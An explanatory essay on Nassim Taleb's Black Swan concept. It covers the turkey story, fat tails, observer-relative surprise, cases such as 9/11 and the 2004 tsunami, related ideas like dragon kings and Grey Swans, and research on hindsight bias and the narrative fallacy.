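# Black Swan events: Taleb's account of unpredictable extremes and what it means for comparing risks

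## What Taleb means by a Black Swan

"Black Swan" is the term that Nassim Nicholas Taleb, an essayist and former trader, uses for an event that is unexpected, has an extreme impact, and looks predictable in hindsight. The name comes from the bird. For most of their history, Europeans knew only white swans and assumed there was no other kind. The Roman satirist Juvenal likened a good wife to a black swan, meaning that nobody would ever meet one. According to The Conversation's *A rare bird*, versions of the phrase passed into several European languages as a way to describe the unbelievable.

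Dutch sailors ended this. One of them, Antonie Caen, noted black birds "as large as swans" off western Australia in 1636, probably the first European sighting. In the better-known encounter, in 1697, Willem de Vlamingh was searching that coast for a lost ship. According to the catalogue record for Valentyn's engraving *Swartte Swanne drift op het Eyland Rottenest* (1724), de Vlamingh went up a river on 10 January, saw large numbers of black swans and named the river after them. The crew caught three, but the birds died before anyone could ship them to Europe. The news spread slowly. In 1792 a French botanist recorded black swans in Tasmania, apparently unaware that Europeans already knew of them. The first living specimens reached Europe in 1804.

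Europeans had never proved that all swans are white, however many white ones they had seen. This is an example of the problem of induction, the question of what justifies reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. Logic alone does not, since a million white swans are consistent with a black one on the next lake. Nor can we justify such reasoning by pointing out that it has worked well so far, because that is itself an inference from past cases to future ones. As Bertrand Russell wrote in *On Induction*, a chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), we have experience of "past futures" but not of "future futures". Philosophers still disagree about the answer. Some, according to *How Not to Know the Principle of Induction*, treat reasoning from experience as part of what it means to be reasonable, while falsificationists try to do without induction.

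Russell argued that probability is always relative to the evidence someone holds. A person who had seen a great many white swans, and knew nothing else relevant, could soundly conclude that all swans were probably white, and the later discovery of black ones does not show that this person reasoned badly. It would have helped to know that colour varies a good deal within many animal species, which makes generalisations about colour unusually risky. Similarly, the bare logical possibility of an exception gives Taleb's argument about deaths little support. The argument depends mostly on claims about what kind of quantity is being counted.

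### Taleb's books and the three attributes

Taleb was born in Lebanon in 1960 and managed portfolios of derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, for about twenty years. In 2008 he became a professor of risk engineering at New York University. His first book for general readers, *Fooled by Randomness* (2001), is mainly about luck in finance and people who mistake it for skill. The swan appears there mostly as a philosophical example. Taleb credited John Stuart Mill with using swans to restate a problem that the Scottish philosopher David Hume posed in the eighteenth century.

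Taleb then applied the idea outside finance. In April 2004, while a US commission was investigating the attacks of 11 September 2001, he used the term for those attacks and for the outbreak of war in 1914 in a newspaper article, *Learning to Expect the Unexpected*. *The Black Swan*, published in 2007, extended the argument to history, science and technology generally. It has sold over three million copies, according to MacTutor's *Prologue to The Black Swan*. Taleb added a long section on robustness to the second edition in 2010, because he had come to think that it is better to become less vulnerable to prediction errors than to try to predict more accurately.

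Taleb defines a Black Swan in the book's prologue, *On the Plumage of Birds*, by three attributes. The first is that the event is an outlier, outside regular expectations, because "nothing in the past can convincingly point to its possibility". People have different expectations, so an event may surprise one person and not another. Taleb also counts it as a Black Swan when something that almost everyone expected fails to happen.

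Second, the event has an extreme impact. The discovery of actual black swans did not, Taleb remarks, since it could have excited few people besides ornithologists. His boldest claim in the prologue is that a small number of Black Swans explains almost everything of importance in the world. His examples include the First World War, the rise of Hitler, the collapse of the Soviet bloc and the spread of the Internet. Such a list proves little, as Taleb admits when he dismisses stringing together well-chosen anecdotes as "naïve empiricism". He rests the claim on the structure of randomness, which makes it statistical and therefore testable, at least for recorded quantities.

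Surprise can also increase an event's impact. Taleb argues that if people had expected the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, fewer of them would have lived on the exposed coasts and an early warning system would have been in place. Surprise matters even more in a deliberate attack, because precautions can stop the attack itself. If airlines had taken the possibility of the 2001 hijackings seriously, they would have fitted locked, bulletproof cockpit doors, and the attack would have failed or never taken place.

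The third attribute is that people explain the event afterward in ways that make it seem less random than it was. In the 2004 article, Taleb traced this to memory, which stores the past most efficiently as a compressed story, and called the result hindsight bias, the usual term in psychology.

A great disaster can easily lack one of these attributes. In the book's *Glossary*, Taleb uses a separate term, Grey Swans, for events such as earthquakes and stock market crashes, which people can take into account to some degree although they cannot calculate the odds precisely.

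### How the Black Swan differs from the logical puzzle

Taleb uses "Black Swan", with capital letters, to discuss the outsized role that extreme events play in many parts of life and how far they undermine prediction. In a footnote to the prologue, he distinguishes this from the logical problem, which is about the possibility of an exception. Readers tend to confuse the two because philosophers had already used swans to discuss that problem. Mill used the statement "all swans are white" in 1843 to illustrate a mistaken induction, as Australian Geographic's *Black swan* recounts, and Karl Popper used the black swan in 1959 to explain how a single observation can refute a theory that no number of observations can establish. Taleb says he chose the image for Juvenal's "rare bird", not for its later use in philosophy.

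Taleb does not always keep to this distinction. In *One Thousand and One Days, or How Not to Be a Sucker*, the book's fourth chapter, he calls the problem of induction the Black Swan problem "in its original form" and traces it back to Sextus Empiricus, a sceptical writer of the second century. The two ideas can be reconciled, because induction is logically insecure everywhere but becomes a practical problem where a single exception can outweigh everything that came before it, as one war can outweigh decades of smaller ones. An exceptionally tall adult might turn up tomorrow, but one person hardly shifts the average height, and Taleb says that in such domains the Black Swan problem either does not exist or is of small consequence.

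By Taleb's definition, a Black Swan can be good or bad. He counts successful inventions and discoveries as positive Black Swans, and considers scientific research and venture capital good places to look for them, since a failed attempt usually loses little and a success can gain enormously. He also thinks that positive Black Swans take effect slowly and negative ones quickly. The computer took decades to change society, whereas during the Lebanese war his grandfather's enemies dynamited two family houses within hours, and rebuilding them took two years. Comparisons of deadly risks involve negative Black Swans, the kind the turkey story describes.

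### The turkey

Taleb adapted his turkey story from Bertrand Russell, who described a man who feeds a chicken every day of its life and finally wrings its neck. Russell observed that the chicken would have benefited from "more refined views as to the uniformity of nature". In Taleb's version, a farmer feeds a turkey for a thousand days, and each feeding strengthens the bird's belief that people, as a general rule, feed turkeys and look after their interests. On the Wednesday before Thanksgiving, the farmer kills it.

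The turkey's records are accurate. Suppose it applied Laplace's rule of succession, which says that if something has happened *n* times out of *n*, the chance of its happening again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten feedings the turkey would put the chance of being fed the next day at 11/12, or about 92 percent. After a hundred it would put the chance at 99 percent, and after a thousand at 99.9 percent. Its confidence is greatest on the evening before the slaughter. Taleb finds this the most worrying part of the story, because every additional day of data makes the turkey surer of something false.

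Taleb offers banks as the human equivalent. Large American banks had lent for years to South and Central American governments and earned steady profits. In the summer of 1982 the borrowers defaulted together, and by his account the banks lost close to everything they had ever made. The earlier profits were real, but they were almost no guide to the risk. Likewise, a friend of Taleb's bought a package of subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with poor credit, after hearing that "30 years of history" showed the trade was safe.

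Taleb made up the turkey's story, so it shows that a long quiet record can precede a disaster, but not how often one does. Many things that have gone on steadily for a thousand days go on for another thousand. Taleb writes that the turkey can learn perhaps a lot about tomorrow from yesterday, though "a little less than it thinks". The butcher is not surprised, because he has information about farming that the turkey could not have got from more days of the same data.

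### From a record of deaths to a risk

An invented hazard can illustrate the few statistical ideas needed to apply the turkey's problem to deaths. Suppose the hazard kills 10, 100 or 10,000 people each year, with the chances below, and that each year's toll is independent of the others.

| Deaths in the year | Chance in any year | Contribution to the mean | Chance of at least this many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
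| 10 | 90% | 9 | 100% |
| 100 | 9% | 9 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 1% |

The first two columns give the *distribution*, meaning the possible outcomes and the chance of each. The *mean*, or long-run average, is the sum of each outcome multiplied by its chance, here 9 + 9 + 100 = 118 deaths a year. The *tail* is the far end of the distribution, where the rare and very large outcomes lie. Statisticians often describe it by the chance of exceeding a given size, such as the 1 percent chance here of more than 1,000 deaths in a year. The one outcome in the tail contributes 100 of the 118 deaths in the mean, or about 85 percent. Statisticians call a tail fat when rare outcomes contribute this much to the mean, and thin when they contribute very little.

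An *annual death rate* is the number of deaths over some stretch of past years, the *observation window*, divided by the number of years. (To compare countries of different sizes, one also divides by population.) It is a *sample mean*, an average of what has happened so far, and people commonly use it to estimate the *true mean*. The true mean is 118 in the example, but outside an invented case nobody can look it up.

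Suppose officials keep records of this hazard for twenty years. The chance that they record no year with 10,000 deaths is 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 82 percent. A typical record without such a year would have eighteen years with 10 deaths and two with 100. That makes 380 deaths, or 19 a year, which is less than a sixth of the true mean even though the officials counted correctly. The record would look the same if the hazard could never kill more than 100 people, in which case 19 a year might be right. Taleb, in *The Fourth Quadrant* (2008), calls this the inverse problem: people observe events but never the distribution behind them, and many distributions fit the same events but give different probabilities for larger ones. He calls it a fallacy to treat the absence of evidence for Black Swans as evidence that there are none.

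A longer record helps, though slowly. Taleb's rough guide is that estimating the frequency of an event that happens once in 1,000 days takes about 3,000 days of data, and one that happens once in 5,000 days takes about 15,000. By that standard, estimating the invented hazard's frequency would take 300 years of records, and even then there is about a 5 percent chance that the worst outcome never appears in them. Few real records run so long, and the hazard itself would probably change over three centuries. The reasoning is also circular, a problem Taleb calls the statistical regress argument. People need data to find out which distribution they face, but they can't judge how much data is enough without already knowing the distribution.

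People usually compare risks by their death rates, as when a commentator sets a year's deaths from terrorism beside a year's deaths in bathtubs. If the largest events are ones that nobody has yet seen, a record of past deaths may be a poor guide to future risk.

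## Unpredictable for whom

Taleb holds that the same event can be a Black Swan for some people but not for others, because they know different things. The turkey's death surprised the turkey, but the butcher had planned it. The attacks of 11 September 2001 were a Black Swan for the victims but not for the hijackers. In a footnote to *On the Plumage of Birds*, Taleb says the worst misreading of his idea is to look for an "objective Black Swan" that would be the same for every observer. In his view, a Black Swan results from the limits of people's knowledge, and mostly from their confidence in that knowledge.

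An event is a Black Swan only for particular people, given what they knew beforehand. Taleb often leaves this out, which makes some of his claims hard to assess.

### The argument against forecasting

Taleb does not set out his argument formally in the prologue, but one can reconstruct it in five steps.

1. People forecast by extending past cases, either directly or through a model.
2. By definition, nothing in an observer's past points convincingly to a Black Swan.
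3. So nobody can forecast an event that is a Black Swan for them.
4. A small number of Black Swans explains almost everything important in history.
5. So nobody can forecast the course of history, and people should prepare for surprises instead of trying to predict them.

Nobody can forecast their own Black Swans, but this is almost trivial, since an event someone had forecast would not be a Black Swan for that person. It does not follow that nobody can forecast the course of history, which is a much stronger claim. The events that shaped history may each have surprised most people while somebody else saw them coming. To rule out forecasting altogether, Taleb also needs to show that nobody can tell beforehand which forecasters to believe. He comes close when he says that many supposed experts, judging by their record, know no more about their subject than the general public. That is a factual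 claim, and the prologue supports it with little more than a complaint about forecasts of things like oil prices and social security deficits.

Taleb's claim that Black Swans explain most of history is also open to dispute. Mueller and Stewart (2016) argue in *The curse of the Black Swan* that democracy, capitalism and improvements in physical well-being came about mostly by gradual trial and error. Shocks sometimes set democracy back, as the Terror in revolutionary France did, and sometimes helped it, as the world wars did by destroying its rivals. Taleb could answer that he counts slow developments such as the computer as Black Swans too. But if any large change that few people expected qualifies, his claim is much less striking.

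In *An ontological investigation of unimaginable events*, Santoli and Siebenbrunner (2018) tried to prove that unimaginable events must occur. They count an event as unimaginable for someone who could not work out any response to it. They assume that at least one event that occurs is as large as any the observer can imagine, and that for every event that occurs, a larger one occurs too. It follows that something beyond the observer's imagination must occur. The logic is sound, but the second assumption fails when size is measured in deaths, since no event can kill more people than are alive.

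### Four cases

Taleb claims that 9/11 happened precisely because people did not think it would. If the risk had been "reasonably conceivable" the day before, he writes, the attack would not have taken place. This reasoning applies to opponents who adapt, but not to hazards such as earthquakes. Attackers look for what defenders have overlooked, so once defenders guard against one kind of attack, it is less worth attempting. Taleb compares this to the restaurant business, where an obvious idea makes nobody rich because someone next door is already using it.

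Taken literally, the claim about 9/11 is false. According to Mueller and Stewart, people had talked for years about hijackers flying an airliner into a prominent target. In 1994 terrorists seized an airliner, and many people believed they meant to crash it into the Eiffel Tower. Taleb can still fairly say that those who could have ordered locks on cockpit doors did not take the danger seriously enough to do so. He imagines a legislator whose law requiring the locks takes effect on 10 September 2001. The airlines would resent the cost and the pilots the inconvenience. Since no attack would follow, the public might decide the money was wasted and vote the legislator out. So even someone who foresaw the attack would have had little incentive to prevent it.

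The Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 killed more than 200,000 people, most of whom probably had no idea that a tsunami could hit them. But large tsunamis had struck the region before, including in 1883, when the eruption of Krakatoa sent waves onto Java and Sumatra that killed tens of thousands. Countries around the Pacific had shared a warning system for decades, while those around the Indian Ocean had none. Nobody could have predicted the date of the earthquake, but the waves took about two hours to reach Sri Lanka, so people there could have been warned without a forecast. The tsunami was a Black Swan for many people on the coasts, but a seismologist would have known that a large tsunami was possible.

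Taleb denies that the financial crisis of 2008 was a Black Swan. He compares it to the crash of a plane with an incompetent pilot, which is almost certain to happen sooner or later. In June 2005 Didier Sornette, who studies crises in markets and other complex systems, posted a paper with Wei-Xing Zhou on whether American house prices were in a bubble. Sornette (2025), in *Mastering Uncertainty*, counts this as an advance warning of the 2006 peak, but predicting a peak in house prices is not the same as predicting a banking collapse. Mueller and Stewart accept that many people suspected a bubble, but argue that the crash should be a Black Swan by Taleb's own definition, because its timing and the extent of its consequences still came as a great surprise.

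Both sides can be right, because Taleb means that a well-informed observer could expect a crash at some point, while Mueller and Stewart mean that hardly anyone expected this crash, at this time, with these consequences. Whether an event is a Black Swan therefore depends on how people describe it as well as on who observes it.

Many governments, financial institutions and journals called Covid-19 a Black Swan, according to *Quantifying the Unexpected* (De Marzo, Gabrielli and colleagues, 2022), although several studies, and Taleb himself, had already pointed out that a new virus could spread. Taleb called it a white swan, meaning an event that was bound to happen eventually. But the warnings gave no date, and few people expected governments to shut down whole economies.

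Taleb applies different standards to these cases. He considers the crisis and the pandemic from the viewpoint of an informed observer and describes them broadly, as a crash or a pandemic at some time. He considers 9/11 from the viewpoint of the victims and describes it narrowly, as airliners flown into the towers. A description as broad as the pandemic's would make 9/11 another terrorist attack on the World Trade Center, which terrorists had already bombed in 1993. The pandemic was also a Black Swan for almost everyone if it is described as narrowly as 9/11.

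### Grey Swans and other neighbours

In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Taleb defines Grey Swans as large deviations that are very rare and have serious consequences but "remain consistent with statistical properties". Whether an event is a Grey Swan also depends on the observer, because people use different statistical models. On 19 October 1987 the US Dow Jones share index lost about 23 percent. Suppose daily moves followed a bell curve, the thin-tailed distribution that fits human heights, with a standard deviation of 1 percent. A fall of 20 percent would then be more than 10⁶⁰ times rarer than a fall of 10 percent. In a power law, the chance of exceeding a given size is inversely proportional to that size raised to a fixed power. If that power is 3, a common estimate for share prices, the larger fall is only eight times rarer. The 1987 crash was therefore a Grey Swan for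 someone using the power law and a Black Swan for someone who trusted the bell curve.

Taleb's concept also resembles Knightian uncertainty. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they cannot. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are yellow or black in unknown proportions. The chance of drawing a red ball is one in three, so a bet on red involves risk. The chance of drawing a yellow ball could be anything from zero to two in three, so a bet on yellow involves uncertainty. Santoli and Siebenbrunner explain that, on the usual reading of Knight, people facing uncertainty know the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. Someone facing a Black Swan may not have considered the event possible or even thought of it.

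An unknown unknown is something that people do not know they do not know. Donald Rumsfeld made the phrase famous as American defence secretary, but it had already appeared in a 1982 *New Yorker* article about the aerospace industry. The article's example was metal fatigue, which caused several crashes of the Comet airliner in the 1950s. Unlike an unknown unknown, a Black Swan must have an extreme impact and need not be unknown to everybody.

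In a perfect storm, people know all the ingredients but are surprised by how they combine. The name comes from a storm off New England in 1991, when the remains of a hurricane merged with other weather systems. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell's *On “Black Swans” and “Perfect Storms”* (2012) associates perfect storms with randomness and black swans with lack of knowledge. An editorial by the American Institute of Chemical Engineers summarizes her idea of a black swan as an event that people cannot imagine because they have known nothing like it. This is much narrower than Taleb's definition, and probably none of the four cases would meet it.

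Paté-Cornell complains that people in industry and government use the terms "black swan" and "perfect storm" as excuses to wait for an accident before managing the risk. She shares some of Taleb's doubts about statistics, because samples are often too small and the system may have changed. But she wants analysts to study how the parts of a system work and fail and to estimate the overall risk from that, while Taleb wants people to become robust to surprises.

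### Dragon kings

Sornette (2009) introduced dragon kings as a direct challenge to Taleb. *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* defines them as extreme events that differ from smaller ones both statistically and in the mechanism that produces them. "King" refers to royal fortunes, which can lie far beyond the distribution of everyone else's wealth, and "dragon" to an animal of a different kind. One of Sornette's examples is Paris, which is several times larger than implied by the power law that fits other French cities. He attributes this to centuries of centralised government.

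Sornette argues that there may be warning signs before dragon kings because they have their own mechanism. Suppose a stock index falls by 10 percent in a day about once in four years, or on one trading day in a thousand. If the falls were independent, three in a row would happen about once in 4 million years. Markets have suffered many crashes of that size in recent decades, so the falls cannot be independent. Sornette's explanation is that investors in a bubble copy one another until the market becomes unstable, and that prices rise faster and faster beforehand. In October 2007 he told a hedge-fund conference that a bubble in Chinese shares would end in early 2008. The audience said this was impossible. About a month later the index fell by 20 percent, and over the next six months it lost more than 65 percent.

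Sornette says his method can predict the end of a bubble but not whether a crash will follow. He chose the examples himself, so they do not show how often the method gives false alarms. His evidence is probably better for materials, since the European aerospace industry routinely uses a related method, based on the sounds of cracking, to test composite structures such as rocket tanks.

According to *Prediction* (2010), supporters of the "black swan" hypothesis think that extreme events come from the same power law as small ones and have no precursors. But Taleb would call an event that fits a known power law a Grey Swan, and a crash that Sornette foresees can still be a Black Swan for investors who ignore him. Dragon kings therefore do not refute the Black Swan concept, though they weaken Taleb's case for giving up on prediction. If dragon kings occur among wars or terrorist attacks, someone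 comparing deadly risks would underestimate the largest events even with a power law that fits the smaller ones.

In *On the meaning of and relationship between dragon-kings, black swans and related concepts*, Glette-Iversen and Aven (2021) found that the relationship between these terms was still unclear despite considerable research.

### Aven's definition and the charge of vagueness

Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk analyst, has tried to make the term usable in his field. Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, defines a black swan as an extreme event that is surprising relative to one's knowledge or beliefs. It may be an event that nobody knew could happen, one that other people knew about but the risk assessors did not, or one that the assessors considered but judged to have negligible probability.

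Better intelligence might have helped officials who knew nothing of the September 11 hijackers' plans, but not officials who had considered such an attack and dismissed it. Covid-19 is harder to classify, since epidemiologists expected a pandemic but did not know when it would come or which virus would cause it. Flage and Aven (2015) use the term "emerging risk" when people have some indication that a new type of event could occur but know little about it. Other risk analysts would reserve "black swan" for events that nobody knew about, because they think wider definitions lead to poor risk management.

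Aven's definition still depends on the observer, so the main objection to Taleb's definition applies to it too. Almost any event surprises somebody, and somebody else usually foresaw it, so no evidence seems able to settle whether an event was a Black Swan. Mueller and Stewart also find it unclear what it means for nothing in the past to "point convincingly" to an event. Pearl Harbor and the Japanese tsunami of 2011 were both unexpected, but few people would have called them impossible. Planners had considered Pearl Harbor a possible Japanese target, and Japan had been building defences against tsunamis for centuries.

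Mueller and Stewart also accuse Taleb of selection bias. He counts only surprises that had an extreme impact, so his definition cannot help anyone find out how often surprises matter. They compare 9/11 with the 1985 bombing of an Air India flight from Canada, which killed 329 people, 280 of them Canadian citizens. Relative to population, Canada's loss was about as large as the United States' loss in 2001, but the bombing had few lasting consequences.

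De Marzo and colleagues tried to replace the observer with a calculation. They take a record of past events whose sizes follow a power law, and estimate from it the largest size that is possible. They then score a new event by its "Blackness":

Blackness = (new event − previous record) / (estimated maximum − previous record)

An event below the previous record scores less than 0 and is White. One that breaks the record but stays below the estimated maximum scores between 0 and 1 and is Grey. One that exceeds the estimated maximum scores above 1 and is Black. The maximum estimated from air accidents up to early March 1974 was about 200 deaths. A Turkish Airlines crash then killed 346 people, which made it the Blackest event examined. By this test 9/11 is also Black and the 1987 stock market crash is Grey. A pandemic would have to kill more than 5 billion people to be Black, largely because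 there have been too few recorded pandemics to estimate a maximum precisely. No maximum could be estimated for wars between states, so no future one could be Black, however many people it killed.

The air crash shows that the calculation still depends on what the observer knows. Since 1970 airlines had been flying wide-body jets, which carried about twice as many passengers as earlier ones. Anyone who knew this could have expected a crash with more than 300 deaths sooner or later. The disaster was a Black Swan only for someone who knew about past accidents but nothing about the new aircraft.

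Taleb replies to such attempts in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* that an objective model is impossible and also "defeats the purpose", because information is incomplete and does not reach everyone. This makes sense if the purpose is to help people avoid being surprised. The butcher knew the date of the turkey's death, so the death was not objectively a Black Swan, but learning this would not help the turkey.

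The reply answers part of the objection, because a term can be relative and still be precise. Every secret is a secret from somebody, but one can often find out whether a particular person knew it. Similarly, one can check a bank's documents to see what chance its risk managers gave in 2006 to a national fall in house prices. But the reply does not help with claims that mention no observer, such as the claim that Black Swans explain almost everything of importance. Nor does it justify Taleb's switching between observers when he judges the four cases.

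Even when we specify the observer, it is hard to judge what that person could have foreseen. Many events called black swans look foreseeable in hindsight, according to *Risk science applied to major risk events in history*. But anyone who searches for warnings of 9/11 today knows which ones to look for, and can ignore the warnings of attacks that never came.

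## Explanations made after the event

Taleb's third attribute of a Black Swan is that people explain the event afterwards, and the explanation makes it look easier to foresee than it was. Psychologists have tested this attribute more directly than the other two, and had been doing so for about thirty years when *The Black Swan* appeared.

### Fischhoff's experiments

The best-known experiments are in Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975). Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The students read, for example, that the Gurkhas were few but brave, and that British officers learned caution only after serious setbacks. The students then gave a probability to each of four possible outcomes.

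Fischhoff divided the students at random into five groups. One read only the passage. Each of the others read the same passage with an extra sentence reporting one of the four outcomes as the true one, so three of these groups received a false report. These are the average probabilities for the Gurkha war, with twenty students in each group:

| Outcome | Students who heard no outcome | Students who heard that this outcome happened |
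|---|---|---|
| British victory (true) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate, peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran the test six times, using four events. In all 24 comparisons, students who believed the reported outcome had happened rated it as more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Their belief about the outcome also affected which facts they considered relevant. On a seven-point scale, students who thought the British had won rated the relevance of the officers' hard-won caution at 5.8, compared with 4.1 among those who thought the Gurkhas had won.

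Raising the odds of an outcome after learning that it happened can be reasonable, because the outcome is evidence. As Fischhoff points out, a judge who had seen four wars just like this one, two of them Gurkha victories, could properly raise the odds after hearing of another Gurkha victory. Fischhoff found a mistake in his second experiment, where he told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still gave the reported outcome a probability 9.2 points higher than students who had not been told. In a third experiment, students guessed the answers of other people who did not know the outcome. Those who knew it themselves guessed 8.7 points higher than those who did not.

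People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various results were, such as a meeting with Mao. Weeks or months later, the same people remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the results they believed had happened. Fischhoff thinks people combine an outcome with what else they know about an event so quickly that they do not notice. They may also reason backwards from the outcome, which hides the ways things could have gone differently, much as solving a maze from the exit hides the wrong turnings.

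Attempts to repeat the second experiment have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, tested 890 people and found an effect of 0.60. This is the gap between the groups' averages divided by the spread of individual answers, and psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, although pooling all the comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. FORRT's catalogue of replications, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, also lists a failed attempt by Pinto (2024). The title and wording of Pinto's study are so close to those of the Brazilian study that the two may share data.

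Fischhoff's review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports the bias in many other settings, including medical diagnosis and court cases. But it does not always appear. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated events as less foreseeable and less inevitable once they knew the outcomes, even though their memories of their own forecasts shifted towards those outcomes. Taleb ascribes the third attribute to "human nature", which probably makes it sound more uniform than it is. Strictly, an event that still seemed unpredictable afterwards would not be a Black Swan.

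According to the same review, warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but reconstructing how things looked beforehand might help. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* offers some support for this. Participants judged a case both with the outcome in mind and as if they did not know it. Two weeks later, they tried again to ignore the outcome. Those who had ended the first session with the "ignorant" judgement put the probability of the true outcome at 54 percent, compared with 63 percent for the others.

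The bias matters for Taleb's argument because it makes people forget that past events surprised them. Someone who remembers half expecting every past shock has little reason to think future ones will be surprising.

### Turning facts into stories

Taleb's own contribution here is the "narrative fallacy", the subject of the sixth chapter of *The Black Swan*. This is the habit of linking a sequence of facts by causes, whether or not there is evidence for the links. He borrows an example from the novelist E. M. Forster. "The king died and the queen died" states two facts, and adding that the queen died of grief makes a plot. The plot is easier to remember, although it contains more information. It is also less likely to be true, because it requires a particular cause as well as the two deaths.

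Taleb also cites Bloomberg News's coverage of US government bonds in December 2003, after US forces captured Saddam Hussein. Bloomberg first reported that bonds had risen, and suggested that the capture might not curb terrorism. Half an hour later bonds had fallen, and Bloomberg attributed this to the capture too, reporting that it made risky investments more attractive. The capture cannot explain either movement if it accounts equally well for both.

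Such stories seem to strengthen hindsight bias. Wasserman and colleagues varied the Gurkha experiment in 1991 and found that the bias disappeared when the passage attributed the outcome to chance. An outcome apparently looks inevitable to people only when they can follow its cause.

Taleb also thinks people draw overly specific lessons from stories. After the First World War, the French fortified the route of the last German invasion, and in 1940 Hitler went around the fortifications. After 9/11, he complains in *On the Plumage of Birds*, people learned to avoid Islamist terrorists and tall buildings, when they should have learned that some events lie largely outside prediction. This is a little unfair, because specific lessons can be useful. Locked cockpit doors, for example, make the same attack much harder to repeat.

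### The warnings before 9/11

*Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, records several striking warnings that, listed together, now seem to point directly to the attacks. In 1995 a terrorist in custody told the Philippine authorities that he and an accomplice had discussed flying a plane into the headquarters of the CIA. In 1998 American intelligence received a report about Libyans who wanted to fly an aircraft into the World Trade Center. In July 2001 the FBI had a report from Arizona about possible terrorists taking an interest in aircraft training, and in August it arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who had behaved suspiciously at a Minnesota flight school. The CIA's director heard about the arrest under the heading "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly".

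But officials did not receive the warnings as a list. The 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red*, another chapter of the report, describes the warnings of 2001 in the order they came. In spring, officials heard about a possible truck bomb outside the White House, an attack in Israel, Saudi Arabia or perhaps India, and a plan to strike London, Boston and New York. On 24 May alone, they dealt with alleged plots in Yemen and Italy and a report of a terrorist cell in Canada. In summer the danger seemed greatest in the Middle East, and possibly at a summit in Genoa, where Italy closed the airspace and placed anti-aircraft batteries at the airport. Officials were especially worried about the Fourth of July, which passed quietly.

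On 6 August 2001 President Bush received a briefing headed "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". It was the 36th item about Bin Ladin or al-Qaeda in his daily briefings that year, and the first about an attack inside the country. It mentioned hijacking as a way to bargain for the release of a prisoner. Aviation officials had considered a suicide hijacking in 1999, but judged it unlikely because it would give the hijackers no chance to negotiate.

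Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, testified that warnings of terrorist threats numbered in the tens of thousands and probably the hundreds of thousands. Suppose there were 20,000, only one was right, and good analysts could make that one look fifty times as credible as any of the others. They could still give it only about a 1 in 400 chance of being right. After the attack, people see the warning that was right and no longer consider the other 19,999. The 9/11 Commission quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who made the same point about Pearl Harbor, that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event.

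### When working backwards is sound

The Commission still thought that American intelligence agencies could have done better. It explains that since Pearl Harbor they had developed a routine for avoiding surprise attacks. Analysts imagine how an enemy might strike, decide which signs would reveal the preparations, and look for those signs. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center had not done this for attacks using aircraft. If it had, the Commission argues, it would soon have noticed that terrorists had no suicide pilot who could fly a large jet, and flight training would have become one of the signs to look for. Analysts would then have had reason to treat the reports from Arizona and Minnesota as possible warnings.

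This argument also works backwards from the outcome, but it is much better than a newspaper's account of the bond market because it relies only on what officials could have known and identifies an omission that readers can check in the records. The Commission is also cautious about what could have prevented the attacks. It reports Clarke's admission that his policy advice would not have done so, even if the government had adopted it at once, and it doubts that putting two of the hijackers on a watchlist would have been enough. The argument still benefits from hindsight, because the Commission knew to begin with aircraft. An analyst in 2000 would have had to repeat the exercise for truck bombs, ships, chemical plants and much else.

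Engineers can sometimes test an explanation made after the event. After two Comet airliners broke up in 1954, British investigators suspected metal fatigue. They put a Comet in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure in its cabin to imitate flights. The cabin burst after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, which showed that fatigue could cause such a failure.

Historians cannot rerun 1914 or 2001 to test an explanation, so they have to rely on weaker checks. For example, they can check whether a supposed cause appears in documents written before the outcome, and whether it would have led a reader of those documents to expect this outcome more than its opposite. Many explanations pass these checks, so Taleb's complaint applies to some historical accounts but not to explanation in general.

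### Who gets credit for prevention

If someone prevents a disaster, there is no event to explain. Taleb illustrates this with an imagined legislator whose law puts locks on cockpit doors by 10 September 2001. The legislator dies thinking that he achieved nothing, and his obituary does not mention the doors. Taleb contrasts him with Richard Grasso, the chairman of the New York Stock Exchange, who received an enormous bonus after the attacks for, as Taleb sees it, ringing the opening bell on television.

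The story is invented, but parts of it fit the record. According to the Commission, a serious review of suicide hijacking could have suggested changes such as stronger cockpit doors. There was little public demand for such doors. As far as the Commission could tell, no American polling organisation asked about terrorism in a major national survey in 2000 or in the first eight months of 2001.

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared US spending on natural disasters with election returns from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster, but not for spending on preparedness. Doubling relief payments gained the party about half a percentage point of the vote. Politicians therefore have little electoral reason to spend on preparedness, even though Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on it prevents about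 15 dollars of future damage.

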